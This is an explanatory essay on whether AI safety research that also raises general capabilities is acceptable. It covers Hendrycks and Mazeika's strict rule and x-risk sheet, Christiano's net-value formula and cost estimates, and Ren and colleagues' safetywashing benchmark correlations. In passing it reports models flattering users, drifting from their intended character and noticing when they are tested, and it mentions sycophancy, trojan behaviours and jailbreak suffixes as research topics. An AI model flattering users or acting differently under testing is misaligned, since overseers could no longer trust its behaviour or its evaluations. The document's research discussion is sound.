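# Choosing AI safety research that may also advance capabilities: alternatives to a strict rule against it

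## The strict rule and the decisions it tries to settle

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Much of it is ordinary machine learning, in which researchers change how they train a model and then test whether it behaves better. Some of those changes also make the model better at other tasks. People who expect very capable AI to be dangerous see this as a drawback, since it may bring dangerous systems sooner, and they disagree about how far safety researchers should go to avoid it. The strictest rule is to avoid such work entirely. Under looser approaches, researchers may weigh the safety benefit against the added capability, check what their safety tests really measure, or do the work and control who sees the results.

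Two teams might try to make a chatbot produce fewer false statements. One trains it not to assert things that its internal representations mark as false. The other teaches it more facts and better reasoning, so that it is wrong less often. Both chatbots then score higher on a truthfulness test, but the second is also better at helping people write code, plan projects or design the next AI system. That extra improvement is a capability externality, an advance in general capabilities that safety research causes as a side effect.

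Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, introduced the idea with three imaginary models. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential.) Model A is the starting point. Model B scores higher than A on a safety metric but no higher on general capabilities. Model C scores higher than A on both. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not call C harmful, but its effect on overall safety is harder to judge than B's, because a more capable model can avoid more mistakes and can also do more damage, on its own or in the hands of someone malicious.

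General capabilities, in their usage, are broad abilities such as accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. "Typical" is there for a technical reason. A theorem in machine learning rules out any method that does best on every mathematically possible task, so "general" can only mean general across the kinds of task people care about. Their longer list runs, regrouped, as follows:

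- predicting, classifying, generating content, compressing data, and estimating the state of a system;
- reasoning, planning, doing research, optimizing, and making decisions in sequence;
- carrying out clear instructions, and being helpful and informative;
- efficiency, scalability, supervised and self-supervised learning, and recursive self-improvement (an AI system improving itself, then using the improvement to improve itself again);
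- open-ended goals, access to the Internet, and anything similar.

Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety research to produce differential progress, meaning that it improves safety more than ordinary growth in capabilities would have anyway. Their example is anomaly detection, the task of flagging inputs unlike those a model met in training. They plot image classifiers' skill at this task against their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. More accurate classifiers tend to detect anomalies better, so a method makes differential progress only if it lifts a classifier above this trend. The AI safety textbook page *Safety and General Capabilities* uses the related term "differential technological development" more broadly, to include slowing down the more dangerous technologies, which a researcher choosing a project usually can't do.

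### How its authors word the rule

*X-Risk Analysis* makes two requests of researchers, and only the stronger is a strict rule. The weaker is to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, or "so to speak, improve a safety-capabilities ratio". The stronger, which Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest "to be even more precautionary", is that "safety research aim to avoid general capabilities externalities". Their practical advice adds that more cautious researchers can check whether a method has "minimal capabilities externalities". A project with a large safety gain and a modest capability gain meets the weaker request but can fail the stronger one.

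*Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of forum posts that Hendrycks co-wrote, uses firmer wording. In the fifth post, Hendrycks and his co-author write that "capabilities externalities should be minimal for research areas at scale". They also write that if a line of research begins to advance general capabilities, "work should be discouraged (this goes for any emerging safety research area)".

Hendrycks defended the stronger request in the comments under *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, a post of January 2023. Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said in the interview that research on capabilities and research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) are "almost the same thing". Hendrycks drew on a distinction from moral philosophy between what makes a choice right and the procedure a person should follow when choosing. He argued that a better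 ratio of safety to capabilities makes a project good, but that researchers under commercial pressure and prone to motivated reasoning should not choose projects by estimating it. As the field grows, he wrote, "the explicit goal should be to measurably avoid general capabilities externalities". Yet even Hendrycks, the strict rule's main defender, treated it as a norm with some tolerance. He conceded that "minimal externalities may be a standard that is not always met", and asked for stronger incentives to meet it.

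The case for the rule also rests on Hendrycks and Mazeika's claim that plenty of important safety problems can be studied without improving models' reasoning. Some researchers object that certain long-term problems cannot be studied until models reason better, so somebody has to improve the reasoning first. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that capabilities research clearly has enough people, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build better models and then use them. The fifth post supports their case with twelve research areas, including honesty, anomaly detection, hidden "trojan" behaviours and defence against cyberattacks, and argues for each that researchers can keep externalities low.

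According to the analysis, some of the research on the list could still advance capabilities. Lie detection might uncover knowledge hidden in a model and so help people get more advanced performance from it. Research on cooperation between AI systems might simply produce agents that play games better. The list makes it plausible that a researcher who follows the rule will always have something useful to do. But the work left off the list might matter more, and that possibility makes the looser policies appealing.

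### The x-risk sheet

To make the rule usable, Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote a fifteen-item questionnaire for researchers to fill in about their own papers. The first eight questions concern long-term impact. In four of these, researchers explain how the work should reduce existential risk, which hazards it addresses directly, which contributing factors it affects, and in what future scenario it could prevent a sudden, large loss of life. The other four are tick-box questions about whether the findings are fragile, whether it is implausible that any practical system could markedly outperform humans at the task, whether the approach depends heavily on human reliability or expert supervision, and whether it trades off strongly against general capabilities or economic usefulness.

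Questions 9 to 14 deal with the balance between safety and capabilities:

- 9: how does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?
- 10: in what way could it hasten general capabilities or the onset of existential risks?
- 11: does it make progress on tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on?
- 12: does it improve, or make it easier to improve, anything on the list of general capabilities?
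- 13: among humans, does general cognitive ability or level of education strongly predict the skill in question?
- 14: does it advance safety along with, or as a result of, advancing other capabilities or the study of AI?

The fifteenth question leaves room for further comments. Under the sheet's instructions, no single answer decides the matter, so the sheet is closer to a structured argument than to a pass/fail test.

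Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the sheet for several published papers, and one example shows how they interpret "minimal". The paper introduced a form of adversarial training, in which researchers train an image classifier on inputs altered to fool it. The method lowers accuracy on normal images and increases training costs, so it raises no concerns under questions 11 to 14. They did tick question 8, because companies have reason to avoid a safety method that makes their product worse. A method can therefore do badly on the sheet by either increasing or reducing capabilities, and the ideal project leaves them roughly unchanged.

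The other paper presented Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games with labels for the morality of each action. To run the experiments in reasonable time, the team modified a widely used software library to generate text from the language model GPT-2 more efficiently. According to the completed sheet, this "contributes to general capabilities research", and efficiency is on the list in question 12. Hendrycks and Mazeika still left the box empty, on the grounds that the change was a minor part of the work and that other tools already gave similar speedups. They were judging how large the externality was and what would have happened without the change, so applying the strict rule also involves some weighing, at least for small effects.

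### Two meanings of "capabilities"

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher known for early work on training models with human feedback, disagreed with Altman and with Hendrycks in the same thread. He thought that refusing all safety work that improves capabilities would rule out realistic approaches to safety and gain only small delays. He objected partly because it seemed to him that people use "capabilities" for "anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term", a definition he found too fuzzy to support a strict rule. Hendrycks replied that by general capabilities he means abilities researchers can measure, not commercial value. He said the main measure in computer vision is accuracy on ImageNet, because it predicts performance on so many other tasks.

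The strict rule applies differently under the two meanings to robustness research, which tries to keep models reliable on unusual or adversarial inputs. If capabilities are measurable general abilities, the outcome depends on the experiment. For image models, Hendrycks and his co-author report that nearly all methods fail to improve ordinary accuracy, and that adversarial training reduces it dramatically. For text models, program-generated attacks have little effect on general capabilities, but handwritten adversarial examples seem to raise them. A team following the strict rule could therefore work freely on image robustness but would have to consider carefully whether to work with handwritten adversarial text.

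If "capabilities" means commercial value, the strict rule excludes almost all robustness research that works. Christiano pointed out in his comments that unreliability keeps companies from using AI in many applications. Research that makes real systems more robust therefore also makes them easier to sell, and the better it works, the more clearly it breaks the rule. Christiano made the same point about honesty, since confident false statements are also a large obstacle to deployment.

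Hendrycks's meaning is better for a rule because a test can show that a researcher was wrong about a method. It also means that what counts as safety research can change. He wrote that if robustness work ever became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, capabilities researchers would take it up in large numbers and safety researchers should move to something else.

His meaning overlaps with commercial value more than the exchange suggests. Helpfulness, efficiency and following instructions are all on his list, and customers pay for all of them. Hendrycks and Mazeika also warn against training models on users' preferences across general tasks, because "users prefer smarter models". And a safer product can speed up AI development by attracting money, even if no general test score improves. Defenders of the rule accept that this happens but judge, without having measured it, that the effect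 is very small compared with that of direct work on capabilities.

### Three decisions

Arguments about externalities tend to treat three decisions as one: whether to do a project, how to measure its success, and whether to release the result. A research team makes these decisions at different times, and each needs its own answer. With the handwritten adversarial text, for example, a team might decide the work is worth doing because it exposes previously unknown failures. It might then count the project a success only if robustness improves by more than general test scores do. And it might publish the failures but withhold the training data that made the model more capable.

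The strict rule governs the choice of project, but much of the evidence for applying it is available only later, when the team decides whether to publish. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure a method's effect on its safety goal and then on stand-ins for general capabilities, such as ImageNet accuracy or scores in Atari video games. Until a team has a method to test, it has only the x-risk sheet and a forecast. None of the sheet's fifteen questions concerns publication, so in practice a researcher who fills it in assumes the finished work will be public. On that assumption, the choice of project is the last chance to prevent a capabilities externality from spreading.

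The four alternatives enter at different points:

| Policy | Decision it governs | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | Whether to do the project | Will capability externalities be absent or minimal? |
| Case-by-case weighing | Whether to do the project | Does the expected safety gain exceed the expected cost of the capability gain? |
| Measuring benchmarks against general capability | How to measure success | Do scores on the safety benchmark simply rise with general capability? |
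| Restricted publication | Whether to release the result | How late, how much of it, and to whom? |
| Nondisclosure by default | Whether to release the result | Is there a good enough reason to let it out at all? |

Only case-by-case weighing is a direct alternative to the strict rule, because both are ways to choose projects. A laboratory could publish everything or delay its papers under either approach.

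The decisions affect one another. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) says that confusion about how researchers can contribute to safety comes partly from the unclear relationship between safety benchmarks and general capabilities. A team may take a rising benchmark score as proof of safety progress when its model has only become more capable, and it then has poor evidence for either policy on choosing projects. An organisation that can keep a result private may also take on a project that the strict rule would exclude, because fewer people could use the capability gain, although the organisation itself still could.

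A strict rule may exclude some decision-relevant empirical work, meaning experiments on real AI systems whose results could change what a developer, regulator or researcher does. Finding out what a system can do often involves getting better performance out of it, and the resulting knowledge also helps whoever builds the next system. The fifth post gives studies of scaling laws (the regularities that link a model's performance to its size, data and computing power) as an example of research that improves understanding and may have externalities. Under question 14 of the x-risk sheet, improving safety by advancing "the study of AI" can count against a project.

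## Weighing each project's safety gain against its capability gain

Case-by-case weighing would let a team do work that advances capabilities whenever it expects the safety gain to outweigh the harm of faster progress. In the comments under *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, Christiano argued for this policy and Hendrycks argued against it. They disagreed about how to score a project and whether researchers should score projects at all.

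Christiano first questioned Altman's claim that progress on capabilities makes systems safer. He was most worried about AI systems that are in some sense trying to cause harm, and for that risk he measured safety progress by how safe systems are when they reach a given level of capability. Reaching that level sooner doesn't help, he argued, because the weaker systems weren't going to kill anyone. He made a partial exception for honest mistakes, since a smarter system is less likely to crash a car or start a war by misreading the situation, but he thought such mistakes were a small part of the potential harm.

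He therefore saw faster progress as mostly a downside, but he would accept it for the sake of robustness research and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly.

### Net value and the ratio

Hendrycks replied that the underlying goal is a better ratio of safety to capabilities. Christiano answered with two imaginary projects. One produces 10 units of safety and 1 unit of capabilities, and the other produces 1 unit of safety and no capabilities. He preferred the first, and suggested that the score should look more like this:

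value = safety progress − X × acceleration

X is the trade-off rate, the amount of safety progress worth as much as avoiding one unit of acceleration in AI development. The mixed project scores 10 − X and the clean one scores 1, so the mixed project scores higher when X is below 9, and they tie at 9. If X is above 10, the mixed project scores below zero, which makes it worse than doing nothing.

Using a literal ratio of safety gain to capability gain reverses the ranking of the two projects. The mixed project has a ratio of 10, while the clean project's ratio is 1 divided by 0, which is undefined but could be treated as infinite. A project with 0.01 units of safety and no capability gain would then also beat the mixed one. Ratios also ignore size. A project with 100 units of safety and 10 of capabilities has the same ratio as one with 10 and 1, but its net value is ten times greater at any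 X below 10.

A team that accepts every project whose ratio is higher than X accepts exactly the projects with positive net value, because the two inequalities are equivalent. But the two rules can disagree when the team has to choose between projects, as it usually does. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote "so to speak" before mentioning a ratio and probably didn't mean for anyone to calculate it. A researcher who did would always choose the project with the least capability gain relative to its safety gain, even if it achieved very little.

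Christiano's example depends on the two projects taking the same effort. He defined the units by labour, so that a unit of safety and a unit of capabilities take similar effort to discover, but he didn't specify how much effort each project takes. If a team could finish ten clean projects in the time the mixed one needs, it would gain 10 units of safety without advancing capabilities, and the clean work would be the better choice at any positive X. The formula favours the mixed project only if it produces more safety than clean work for the same effort.

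Christiano thought such routes were common. In his view, machine learning advances largely by solving problems that systems already have, and customers care about many of the same problems. Hendrycks thought researchers could often separate safety goals from capability goals. In his analysis, truthfulness combines accuracy (having correct beliefs), calibration (reporting them with the right confidence) and honesty (reporting them as the model internally represents them). Accuracy is a capability goal and the other two are safety goals, so a team can work on calibration and honesty without working on accuracy. Where such a split is possible, a team doesn't have to choose between 10-and-1 and 1-and-0, so it should look for the split before comparing the projects' gains.

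### An estimate of the cost

Christiano gave no value for X in that exchange. He said the question ought to be quantitative, and complained that he had seen no reasonable back-of-envelope calculation to support the safety community's emphasis on externalities. A calculation appeared in early 2023 under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a forum post from people at Conjecture, an AI safety company. The post criticised Christiano by name, and the comment with the calculation is apparently his. It uses three quantities:

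- A is the number of researchers working on existential safety as a share of all AI researchers. He put it at 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one counts.
- B is how much those researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore externalities, as a share of what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
- C is how many times worse a month of faster capabilities progress is than a month of extra safety progress is good. He guessed 10.

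If the whole safety field works for a month, safety advances by a month and capabilities advance by an extra A × B months. Each extra month of capabilities progress does C times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good, so the harm is A × B × C times the benefit, or between 1% and 10% of it.

Christiano thought most corrections would lower this estimate. The calculation treats safety research as a tenth of everything that reduces the risk, but capabilities research as the only thing that brings dangerous AI closer. He attributed under 30% of that progress to capabilities research, and the rest to better computing hardware, experience with products, a growing workforce and so on. He personally estimated the harm at about 1% of the benefit.

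He compared this with the harm from avoiding topics. He guessed that if safety researchers avoided 30% of possible topics, the damage would be at least two to four times as great as if they cut work on every topic by 30%. Early work on a topic tends to be the most valuable, and a field that avoids the topic gets none of it. The multiplier is rough, since four times 30% is more than the field's entire output, but avoiding some topics plausibly does more damage than an even cut.

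His result is sensitive to the inputs. He reported that others in the safety community seemed to put B nearer 100%, and nearer 1,000% for what they regard as good alignment work. He also suggested that safety research might be only one of a hundred comparable efforts to address the risk, which would put C at about 100.

| Assumptions | Harm as a share of benefit if A is 1% | Harm as a share of benefit if A is 10% |
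|---|---|---|
| Christiano's guesses (B = 10%, C = 10) | 1% | 10% |
| Higher side effects (B = 100%, C = 10) | 10% | 100% |
| Very high side effects (B = 1,000%, C = 10) | 100% | 1,000% |
| More valuable delay (B = 10%, C = 100) | 10% | 100% |

Christiano accepted that externalities are worth thinking about if B is 100%, and are a major consideration in choosing projects if B is ten times that. The size of B is a factual question about how safety research affects capabilities, separate from the question of how valuable delay is.

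The same guesses imply a value for X. The imaginary example had 10 units of safety for 1 of capabilities, which corresponds to B = 10%. If progress is proportional to labour, and safety researchers are a tenth of the field, then the labour that advances safety by a month would advance capabilities by a tenth of a month. One unit of capabilities then offsets A × C units of safety, so X is between 0.1 and 1. For X to reach the break-even value of 9, C would have to be 90 if safety researchers are 10% of the field and 900 if they are 1%. On these numbers, Christiano's preference for the mixed project is fairly secure, as long as the mix is ten to one.

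### What fixes the trade-off rate

A month of delay gives every kind of preparation another month, not only safety research. Christiano's figure of 10 for C is in effect a guess about how many other kinds matter as much. He thought C had been far lower in the past, when hardly anyone was preparing, and expected it to rise as the wider world began to respond to AI. By that reasoning, his guess from early 2023 is too low for any later year in which governments and companies are doing more to prepare.

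The value of delay also depends on what a person is trying to do. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a more recent forum post, lists efforts that are limited by calendar time: campaigning for a pause in AI development, raising money for a promising alignment technique, and building technology to verify how other parties use their computing power. Better AI systems would not necessarily make up for lost time. The post gives the example of lobbying, where AI developers will have the best models and the most computing power, and will probably use them to argue against a pause. Someone who is counting on a pause should therefore use a higher X than someone who plans to have AI systems do the safety research.

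A related dispute is whether safety research can go faster with more people. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that alignment progress is serial, with each step depending on the one before, while capabilities work can be split among many people. If he is right, hiring more people can't make up for a lost month, and C should be higher. Christiano disagreed and thought Soares had offered little evidence.

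The Conjecture post argues that the harm from advancing capabilities grows with time. It reasons that early progress in a technology looks exponential, so lifting the curve slightly now could bring the first lethal system much closer. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who has worked at DeepMind, replied that the "small" lift in the post's graph would cut the remaining time by a third to a half. He also objected to the argument from compounding. If capabilities grow as e^(rt) and a discovery multiplies their level by m, every later threshold arrives ln(m)/r sooner, whether the discovery comes early or late. That is how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same gain, so compounding doesn't add to the acceleration.

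Shah's point holds whenever the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached. It can fail if a discovery attracts investment that would not otherwise have been made. Conjecture's side moved to this argument, using the example of a discovery that brings in $2 billion, growing at 20% a year. A team estimating how much it speeds up progress should therefore ask how long others would have taken to make the same discovery and, separately, whether the result will attract new investment.

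The value of a month also depends on when it comes. Christiano suggested that making AI look a year more advanced today might bring the dangerous period forward by only half a year, because building computing capacity, training people and developing products also take time. The other half-year would be regained later, when he expected safety work to be much more useful. If later years are worth twice as much as present ones, losing a year now and regaining half a year later balance out. In 2023, he thought faster progress had been good on balance until about the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and had probably been harmful since, though less harmful than it seems if the regained time is ignored. Conjecture's side agreed that there had been a turning point but placed it at GPT-2.

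The evidence for this correction is weak. A commenter from AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of technological change, thought Christiano was probably right that faster progress now means slower progress later. But in the group's unpublished data on AI and other technologies, large advances seemed to have no effect on the later rate of progress. The commenter called the work very preliminary, with a small dataset and no rigorous statistics.

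Some people reject the assumption that X is positive. Altman, in the interview that started the original exchange, said the safest world is one with a short timeline and a slow takeoff, where very capable AI arrives soon but then improves gradually. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett’s Shortform*, a running thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, writes that he disagrees with most effective altruists about whether to speed AI up or slow it down. He complains that slowing it down has become a "sacred" value in that community, although it rests on empirical claims he finds questionable. If X is zero, capability externalities drop out of the formula, and if it is negative, they count in a project's favour. Two honest teams with the same forecasts could therefore make opposite choices, however carefully they estimated the other inputs.

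Christiano suspected that many people who call a project harmful on balance because it advances capabilities don't believe that it makes AI safer. If so, he wrote, they should argue that, because a project with no safety gain is a waste of effort even if it causes no harm by advancing capabilities.

### A good standard may be a poor procedure

Hendrycks bases his case for a firm rule on the philosophers' distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. Someone may believe the right act is always the one with the best consequences and still resolve never to break a promise, because people who weigh the consequences each time tend to find reasons to break inconvenient promises.

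Hendrycks also feared that researchers who weigh safety against capabilities for themselves can easily mistake the profitable project for the safe one when the effects are uncertain and the rewards for making models superhuman are large. He therefore rejected a looser rule for a large field, under which researchers would pursue particular capabilities whenever they expected this to reduce risk later. He said that some alignment teams were already hastening dangerous AI and cited OpenAI's InstructGPT work, but Christiano disputed that example. Hendrycks acknowledged that he might be "particularly risk-averse".

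The spread of results in the table supports him. With inputs that serious people have proposed, the harm ranges from 1% of the benefit to ten times it, so a team that wants a particular answer can find defensible inputs that produce it.

How much the bias matters depends on X. Suppose that some projects look like Christiano's 10-and-1 project in advance but turn out to produce 1 unit of safety and 5 of capabilities. A team under the strict rule always takes the clean project, worth 1. At X = 1, a genuine 10-and-1 project is worth 9 and a misjudged one is worth −4, so the team does better by weighing if more than 5 in 13 of the mixed projects it accepts are genuine. At X = 5, the values are 5 and −24, and it needs more than 25 in 29. The misjudged projects are invented for illustration, but the pattern is general. Even researchers who are easily fooled should weigh projects if acceleration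 does little harm, but only very good judges should if it does a lot.

Christiano answered that Hendrycks was applying deontology, the view that some acts are wrong regardless of their consequences, in a case where most of the good arguments for it don't apply. He didn't list those arguments, but familiar ones are that people have rights others may not trade away, that society depends on people keeping their word, and that people judge their own cases badly. A researcher whose robustness paper makes better chatbots arrive a few hours sooner has broken no promise and injured no identifiable person. But the third argument, which Hendrycks was making, does apply.

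A better reply to it uses Christiano's numbers. If the harm is between 1% and 10% of the expected benefit, a team could overestimate its safety gain tenfold and still break even at worst. If B is 100%, the harm is between 10% and 100% of the expected benefit, and a team that made the same mistake would break even at best and do ten times as much harm as good at worst. The argument over procedure therefore depends largely on the factual argument over B.

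*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* takes a position between the two, that researchers may advance capabilities for the sake of safety only when the case is overwhelming. It compares this to theft, which most people think is occasionally necessary, but only on very strong evidence. One reason for the high bar is that money and prestige flow to capabilities work, so people find arguments for it faster than arguments against it. Another is that any group can go ahead without asking the others. Even without bias, when many teams independently assess the same risky project, the team that most overestimates its value is the most likely to do it. The post was aimed mainly at people who advance capabilities on purpose, as Conjecture's side explained in the comments, but both reasons also apply when capability gains are a side effect.

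Shah disputed the claim about incentives. He said alignment researchers are influenced more by discomfort at contributing to a possible catastrophe, social approval for working on safety rather than capabilities, a taste for philosophical puzzles, and the wish to do something important. At the two places he had worked, he saw little sign of the incentives the post described. A commenter from OpenAI reported the opposite, saying that capabilities work is easier to fund and carries more prestige, and that resisting wishful thinking about the danger takes a lot of willpower. Both were describing their own experience and may be right about their own workplaces. If Shah's description fits a team, its members may be rejecting good projects because of a small capability gain, and a stricter rule would make that error worse.

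Christiano did not always act on his own estimates either. He wrote that Anthropic's work speeds up AI but that its expected impact still seemed good to him. He also wrote that he would not do such work himself, partly for the kinds of reasons the post had given and partly because of broader moral intuitions. Conjecture's side asked why he would decline a plan he expected to do good. One possible answer draws on Hendrycks's distinction between a criterion for judging plans and a procedure for deciding what to do. A person can judge a plan good by the criterion and still follow a procedure of not acting on such judgments.

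### Capabilities chosen for their use to safety

Some researchers propose deliberately improving selected capabilities that safety research needs. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* discusses several examples. Greenblatt and Stastny want AI systems to become able to automate safety work earlier relative to when they reach more dangerous milestones, and acknowledge that some general acceleration may be unavoidable. A project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, aims to improve models' conceptual reasoning, which is reasoning about questions, such as those in philosophy, where nobody can look up the right answer. The strict rule excludes these projects because reasoning is on Hendrycks and Mazeika's list of general capabilities, but case-by-case weighing could allow them.

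The post considers these projects and argues against them, mainly because safety and capabilities research are held back by many of the same problems. Current models form beliefs poorly, handle messy conceptual problems badly and are unreliable when nothing checks their answers. Fixing any of these would help both kinds of research. Narrow improvements also tend to help with other tasks. Prompting a model to think step by step looked like a modest way to get more careful answers, but it led to the training methods behind today's reasoning models. Training on logic puzzles has improved scores on unrelated mathematics tests. In the formula, B for these projects may be much closer to 100% than to 10%.

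The safety gain may also be smaller than it looks. AI systems would need to be both competent and trusted before people could hand safety research over to them. According to the post, trust is likely to be the harder part, since models still flatter users and depart from their intended character, while competence will probably come with ordinary progress. A team that wants a successful handover could therefore work on trust directly. One suggestion is to stop models from noticing when someone is testing them, which looks about as productive and carries less risk.

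This last argument improves on Christiano's original formula. A project can have positive net value and still be a mistake if a safer project with a similar gain was available. The post calls the proposed work a bad bet that takes on unnecessary risk, without claiming that it would do more harm than good. It also invites defenders of the work to give examples of someone improving a narrow capability by a method that would not transfer to other capabilities.

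It also identifies a form of motivated reasoning that reviewers can look for. Some people claim both that improving conceptual reasoning is easy, because the big companies have neglected it, and that the work won't speed up AI, because those companies have already found all the easy improvements. These claims can't both be true if conceptual reasoning overlaps with general capabilities.

### Checks on a biased estimate

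The post recommends two safeguards for research that could advance both safety and capabilities. Researchers should invite critics to attack the plan, in public unless the idea itself is dangerous to share, and they should commit in advance to a policy for handling any dangerous information they produce. Committing early helps because a team knows least about what it stands to gain before it has results, and a striking result would give it a reason to judge that result harmless.

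A written estimate could do the same for the choice of project. Before starting, a team would record the safety gain it expects, how long others would take to reach the same capability gain, the value of X it is using, and the best cleaner project it is turning down. It would also record the break-even X, the value at which the project stops being worthwhile. Readers who disagree about the value of delay could still use the estimate by comparing their own X with the break-even figure. Their disagreement would hardly matter for a project with a break-even X of 50, but it would determine whether a project with a break-even X of 2 is worthwhile.

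Outside reviewers would help with motivated reasoning only if they don't share the team's motives. Colleagues at the same company stand to gain from the same product, and reviewers from the safety community may be biased in the opposite direction, for the reasons Shah described. Requiring several independent groups to agree would also prevent a project from going ahead just because the most optimistic team favors it, though each additional reviewer is another person who knows the idea. A team could also add a safety margin by accepting a project only if the expected gain is, say, at least ten times the expected harm. On Christiano's guesses, ordinary safety research would pass that test, but just barely if safety researchers are 10% of the field. With B at 100%, it would pass only if they are 1%.

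Researchers fall short of this in practice. Hendrycks and Mazeika's completed x-risk sheets come closest to written estimates, but they contain no quantities, and researchers filled them in for their own papers after finishing the work. Conjecture said it had adopted an infohazard policy (rules for handling information that could do harm) because it was concerned about externalities. That policy governs who sees a result rather than whether anyone should produce it. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* praises Greenblatt and Stastny for stating the trade-off openly, but names no group that has adopted either safeguard it recommends. Without a record of forecasts and outcomes, nobody can say whether researchers who weigh their own projects are biased by a factor of two or fifty, and the case for a firm rule depends heavily on how large that bias is.

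## Measuring whether a safety benchmark tracks general capability

Forecasting how much a project will improve safety requires some test of safety, but a higher score may reflect only a more capable model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such a gain as progress on safety. In their 2024 paper of that name, they tested whether each of dozens of benchmarks ranks a set of models in the same order as a general measure of capability.

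### The calculation

The method has four steps:

1. Run a set of models on ordinary capability benchmarks and put the scores in a matrix, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark marked out of 10 counts as much as one marked out of 100.
3. Find the first principal component of the matrix, PC₁, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. The capabilities score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ, its row of results multiplied by those weights.
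4. Run the same models on a safety benchmark, reverse the scale if a high score means less safe, and compute the Spearman correlation between the safety scores and the capabilities scores.

The principal component works like a weighted average. Step 2 gives every benchmark the same spread, so the heaviest weights go to benchmarks that rise and fall with most of the others. In the comments under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's forum post summarising the paper, one author suspected that a plain average would give very similar results.

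Spearman correlation compares only the order of the models. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, n is the number of models, and there are no ties, then:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose five models have capability ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, from weakest to strongest, and safety ranks 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4. The differences are 1, −1, 0, 1 and −1. Their squares add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, which Ren and colleagues would write as 80%. Identical rankings give 100% and reversed rankings give −100%.

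Ranks don't show how much the scores differ. As models improve, scores might rise from 20 to 90 on one benchmark and from 20 to 22 on another, and both would show a correlation of 100%. A reader commented on the post that nobody would advertise a model because of a tiny improvement. An author agreed in reply that a benchmark whose scores vary little between models is usually less open to safetywashing.

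The main study used 26 open-weight chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. The first principal component explained 70.8% of the variance in the capability scores. For 27 base models, which have not had the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot, it explained 78.3%. As a cross-check, the team correlated safety scores with the computing power used in training, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the chat models.

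To decide what counts as a high correlation, they noted that pairs of their capability benchmarks correlated at 67.5% on average, and that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. They counted anything below 40% as low. That cutoff is sensible for 26 models, since two unrelated rankings of 26 models would correlate beyond about ±39% roughly one time in twenty.

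### The results

Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. The table gives some contrasting results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
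| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | It answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| GCG jailbreaks | It resists harmful requests with a computer-generated suffix | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user favours | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Researchers use GPQA in experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, which is why it is on a list of safety tests even though it looks out of place there.

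Parts of the same benchmark can give opposite results. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about people from different groups. Its correlation with general capability is −37.3% when the context leaves the answer open, but 76.8% when the context settles the answer, because the question then tests reading comprehension. BBQ includes the second kind of question for comparison with the first, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind reported it as a safety metric.

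They suggest three reasons for safetywashing: people assume that work from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher is safety work, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants. These are explanations rather than findings, but they resemble the motivated reasoning that Hendrycks worried would affect case-by-case weighing.

### Why two measures of calibration disagree

Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its success rate, on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy on the exam, while root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. (For calibration they used accuracy on the same dataset in place of the capabilities score.)

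The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a model gives and what turns out to be true, counting true as 1 and false as 0. RMS calibration error groups answers by the model's confidence, c, and compares c with the share of answers in the group that are right, p. If one looks only at the answer the model chose, the Brier score splits into two terms:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

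The first term is the square of the RMS calibration error. The second, called the refinement term, shrinks as p approaches 100%, whatever confidence the model outputs.

A model that always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that always reports 99% and is right 95% of the time is overconfident, but its Brier score is 0.04² + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. Lower is better on both Brier score and RMS calibration error. The overconfident model has the better Brier score because it is right more often, even though its RMS calibration error is 4 percentage points and the other model's is 0.

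The correlation can also change with the dataset and the scoring rule. For RMS calibration error, it is 20.1% on MMLU but 47.9% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The PIQA figure is above the paper's threshold for a low correlation. TruthfulQA's 81.2% comes from the multiple-choice version. When models write their own answers and a judge marks only whether they are true, the correlation is 32.8%, partly because a model can score well by declining to answer. It rises to 72.9% when the judge also requires answers to be informative. Researchers therefore shouldn't generalize a capabilities correlation from one test and scoring rule to a whole subject such as truthfulness or calibration.

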